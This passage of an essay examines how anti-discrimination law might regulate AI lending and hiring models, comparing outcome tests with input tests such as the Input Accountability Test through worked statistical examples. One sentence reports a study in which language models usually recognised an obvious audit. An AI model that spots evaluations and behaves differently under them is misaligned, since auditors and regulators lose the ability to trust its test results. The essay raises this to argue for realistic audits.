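Suppose minority borrowers in the regulator's set would pay 0.9 percentage points more on average, but the gap is 0.4 points among people with the same income, debts and loan size, and 0.1 points among those who also have the same credit score. Whether the model passes may depend on whether a credit score is a legitimate reason to charge someone more. Gillis calls this a normative question, which no calculation can answer, and admits that including credit scores in the comparison could hide a source of disadvantage. If the lender's old method produced a gap of 1.3 points, the new model would be an improvement even if the regulator considered 0.4 points too much.

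Upstart, an American lender that uses education among other facts to price loans, has faced both comparisons. In 2019 the CFPB reported the results of Upstart's own comparison with a hypothetical model that used traditional features and no machine learning. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants, and its average interest rate on approved loans was 16% lower. In *Discriminating Credit Algorithms*, Gillis describes a less favourable 2020 study by an advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center. The study compared offers to similar hypothetical borrowers and found that a graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, would pay more than a graduate of New York University. Both findings can be true, so a regulator has to decide how much weight to give each.

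### How far the argument reaches training data

The inputs Gillis discusses are features of borrowers, such as income or education. Her simulation did not vary the quality of the training records. In a footnote, she sets aside proposals to modify the training data, citing Cofone's *Algorithmic discrimination is an information problem* (2019) as an example. She thinks such proposals often lack a clear aim and do not address real differences between the people the model is later applied to. Her evidence therefore applies only indirectly to laws like the EU's Article 10.

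Part of Gillis's argument also applies to training data. Gillis holds that nobody can reliably predict from the inputs whether a gap will grow or shrink, and the experiments described earlier, such as balancing photographs by sex, support the same conclusion.

Her point about substitutes does not extend to labels. If a lender deletes race, other columns can supply much of the same information. But if collections staff recorded late payments more harshly for one group, the other columns may contain no trace of what really happened, so correcting the labels can restore information that adding or removing features can't.

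The outcome test needs good data too. The hypothetical borrowers have to resemble real applicants, and a regulator that wants to compare prices with true risk needs accurate repayment records. Even a law that judged only outcomes would have to set some standard for the data used in testing.

### The Input Accountability Test

Other scholars think regulators can still judge inputs if they use a better method. *Algorithmic Accountability*, by Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, bases its method on *Dothard v. Rawlinson*, a 1977 US Supreme Court case. A prison system wanted strong guards but did not measure strength. Instead, it set a minimum height and weight, which excluded many women. The Court accepted that strength could be a legitimate requirement but rejected the height and weight rules because nobody had shown how they related to the strength the job required.

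Bartlett and colleagues turn this reasoning into a statistical test with three steps:

1. Identify the quality the employer is looking for, called the target, and confirm that the business needs it.
2. Take one input and separate the part that varies with the target from the part left over.
3. Check whether the leftover part is correlated with a protected trait. If it is, the input fails.

For height, the calculation is

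height = a + b × strength + e

e = c + d × woman + u

where e is the part of a person's height that strength does not explain, "woman" is 1 for women and 0 for men, and u is whatever remains. Height passes if d is indistinguishable from zero.

Suppose a prison tests 200 male and 200 female guards, each of whom can lift either 40 kg or 60 kg.

| | Men | Women | Average height of both |
|---|---|---|---|
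| Can lift 40 kg | 50, average height 174 cm | 150, average height 162 cm | 165 cm |
| Can lift 60 kg | 150, average height 178 cm | 50, average height 166 cm | 175 cm |

The last column gives the height predicted from strength alone. Weaker men are 9 cm taller than this prediction and stronger men are 3 cm taller, so men exceed it by 4.5 cm on average. Women fall short of it by 4.5 cm, so d is −9 cm and height fails. A minimum height of 170 cm would exclude a typical woman who can lift 60 kg and admit a typical man who can lift only 40 kg.

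Now suppose a grip meter reads 35 for every guard who can lift 40 kg and 50 for every guard who can lift 60 kg. Grip passes the test because the readings depend only on strength. A prison that required a reading of 50 would accept 75% of the men and 25% of the women, an impact ratio of 0.33. The test allows this unequal result because the difference comes entirely from strength, which the job requires.

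Bartlett and colleagues also criticise the idea that a model is acceptable if it predicts well. A rule proposed by the US housing department in 2019 would have let lenders rely on predictive accuracy as part of their defence, but the final rule left this out. In the example, height does predict strength, so accuracy alone would not reveal what is wrong with using height.

In *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2020) also argue that outcome rules may permit illegitimate discrimination or require corrections that courts would probably reject. The prison example shows both problems. If the law required the prison to hire men and women at the same rate, it could comply by keeping the height rule and lowering the minimum for women. It would still prefer tall people to strong ones, and it would hold men and women to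 different standards, which is disparate treatment.

This is a strong objection to requiring equal selection rates, but a much weaker one to comparing equally qualified people. That comparison would show that the prison rejected strong women and accepted men who were no stronger.

Gillis replies that the test requires knowledge nobody has. For lending, the researchers rely on an economic model in which repayment depends on factors such as income, debt, wealth and living costs. But repayment also depends on other factors. For example, research on small loans in poor countries suggests that people may default less when they have to repay in public. Gillis also predicts that even traditional credit features would fail the test, which might leave lenders unable to adjust prices to individual risk at all.

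In a presentation of their work on credit, Bartlett and colleagues reported that the test gave workable results. One measure of the model's fit to the data fell only about 2%, from 0.108 to 0.1054. This counters the prediction for one application, but it does not show how many features would fail the test elsewhere, or whether the loss of accuracy fell mainly on particular borrowers.

The test has other difficulties, some of which Bartlett and colleagues discuss. In a very large dataset, even a trivial correlation is statistically significant, so someone has to decide how much correlation is too much. Checking features separately would also miss combinations, such as the phones and application times described above.

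Biased labels can also distort the test. Suppose supervisors wrongly record half of the stronger women as able to lift only 40 kg. The difference between men and women in the leftover part of height would fall from 9 cm to 7 cm, although nobody's height or strength had changed. Height would look like a fairer measure because the supervisors had underrated women.

### Other objections to outcome tests

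Regulators can test an automated lender on hypothetical borrowers before its release, which largely answers the common objection that they can measure outcomes only after a system has harmed someone. The test is less useful where loan officers can overrule the model, because it shows what the model recommends but not what the officers decide. Conditions can also change after release, so a good test result may not hold months later.

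Outcome tests require an agreed measure of fairness and information about people's groups. Agreeing on a measure is a burden, but legislators must then state what they consider fair. A duty to use "representative" data leaves a similar choice unresolved. Before release, only the regulator's test set needs group information, so the lender would not have to ask its customers about their race. Monitoring real customers afterwards would require asking their race or estimating it.

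A more serious worry is that companies will adopt quotas to avoid trouble. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a city had discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because they showed large racial disparities and it feared being sued. A group of mostly white firefighters then sued the city, and the US Supreme Court ruled in their favor in 2009. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* explains that the decision cast doubt on whether laws against disparate impact are constitutional, and that the Court's later ruling on race in university admissions strengthened that doubt.

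Some companies have nevertheless corrected outputs directly. In June 2022 the US government sued Meta, alleging that its algorithms disproportionately showed Facebook advertisements for homes in mostly Black areas to Black users, and those for homes in mostly white areas to white users. Meta quickly agreed to add a second algorithm that rebalances the audience for each advertisement. According to *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025), the civil penalty was $115,054, the most the Fair Housing Act allowed. For a company of Meta's size, having to change its system probably mattered far more than the fine.

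A law can reduce the pressure for quotas by requiring a company to explain a gap, rather than treating the gap as an automatic violation. Records about the data also help, because a lender that traces a gap to inconsistent labels can correct them. A lender that faces a penalty without knowing the cause is more likely to change the numbers for one group.

Outcome tests are also harder to apply to general-purpose models. The company that makes a language model does not know whether a customer will use it to plan meals or reject job applicants. The customer knows the use but can't inspect the training text, and a small employer has too few applicants for a precise test. It makes sense for the maker to document how it trained the model and test common high-stakes uses, such as screening CVs, and for a company that sells a hiring tool to test the finished product with its own instructions. These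 tests have to be realistic, since the models in Vohra and Ravikiran's study usually identified an obvious audit when asked about it.

Finally, a system can pass an outcome test and still perpetuate an injustice. If a lender charges the underpaid woman in the earlier example the same as a man with her salary, it treats similar borrowers alike, even though her pay is unfairly low. A lender could also exploit desperate people of every race equally. Stricter rules about data would not help, because the records could all be accurate in both cases. Gillis suggests that regulators could gradually tighten the baseline they use to judge new models, so that existing gaps do not become a permanent standard. That would put some pressure on lenders, but stopping exploitative loans requires a law about the loans themselves.

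### Combining tests of outcomes with records of data

Langenbucher (2022) argues in *Consumer Credit in The Age of AI* that discrimination law alone is a poor fit for AI lending. The law focuses on the cause of a decision, but a model may rely on a set of correlated facts that even the lender does not understand. She proposes working on rules for quality control, credit reporting and privacy, transparency and responsible lending, and debating who should bear the cost of equal access to credit.

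Under a combined system, before a model's release, the lender might record where its loan data came from, how staff produced the labels and who is missing from the data, and the regulator would run the model on a test set of the regulator's own. If the gap between similar borrowers exceeded a published limit, the lender would have to justify or fix it before using the model. Once the model was in use, the lender would report approvals, prices and defaults by group each year.

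Suppose the gap in approval rates is 4 points at release and 12 points a year later, after the lender retrained its model. The outcome test shows that the gap has widened but not why. If the lender's records show that the collections office adopted a new definition of default in March, the lender's staff know to check the loans labeled under that definition. They can relabel the affected loans, retrain the model and have the regulator repeat the test.

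These records should count as evidence of what caused a gap and how carefully the lender acted. They should not excuse a gap that the lender could reasonably have removed, because a lender could then document a problem thoroughly and leave it unfixed. A lender also should not benefit from having no records, so a regulator could presume that an unexplained gap is unjustified until the lender shows otherwise.

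The main danger of this arrangement is that companies might record as little as possible, because honest records could help people sue them. Lower penalties for faults that a company finds, reports and repairs itself would give it a reason to look for them, though applicants who lost money should still be able to claim compensation.

The right balance between outcomes and data depends on the setting.

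| Setting | Main tool | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer loans | Outcome tests before and after release | Lenders make many similar decisions and later learn who repaid, at least among approved borrowers. |
| Rare but serious failures, such as a dangerous drug dose | Checks of the data and design, and tests of dangerous cases | There are too few failures to compare groups reliably. |
| Many small groups, such as people with different disabilities | Records of who is missing, targeted trials and human review | Ordinary statistics are too imprecise. |
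| Models that copy past human decisions | Checks of the labels, followed by outcome tests | The test labels may contain the same prejudice as the training labels. |
| General-purpose language models | Documentation from the maker and outcome tests for each use | No single company knows both the training text and every use. |

Outcome tests work poorly for rare failures. If a system recommends a dangerous dose to one patient in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 patients has about a 90% chance of finding no such case. Even with 100,000 patients from each of two groups, 10 failures in one group and 20 in the other could plausibly be due to chance. A hospital should look for these failures before patients are injured. It can check whether the training data includes, for instance, patients with unusual kidney function, and test the system on invented patients for whom the wrong dose would be most dangerous.

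Comparing many small groups can produce false alarms as well as imprecise estimates. An auditor who makes 32 independent comparisons at the usual 5% level has about an 80% chance of finding at least one "significant" gap in a fair system. Stricter thresholds reduce false alarms but make real bias harder to detect. For a hiring system used by disabled applicants, having people with different disabilities try the system and report where it fails may be more useful.
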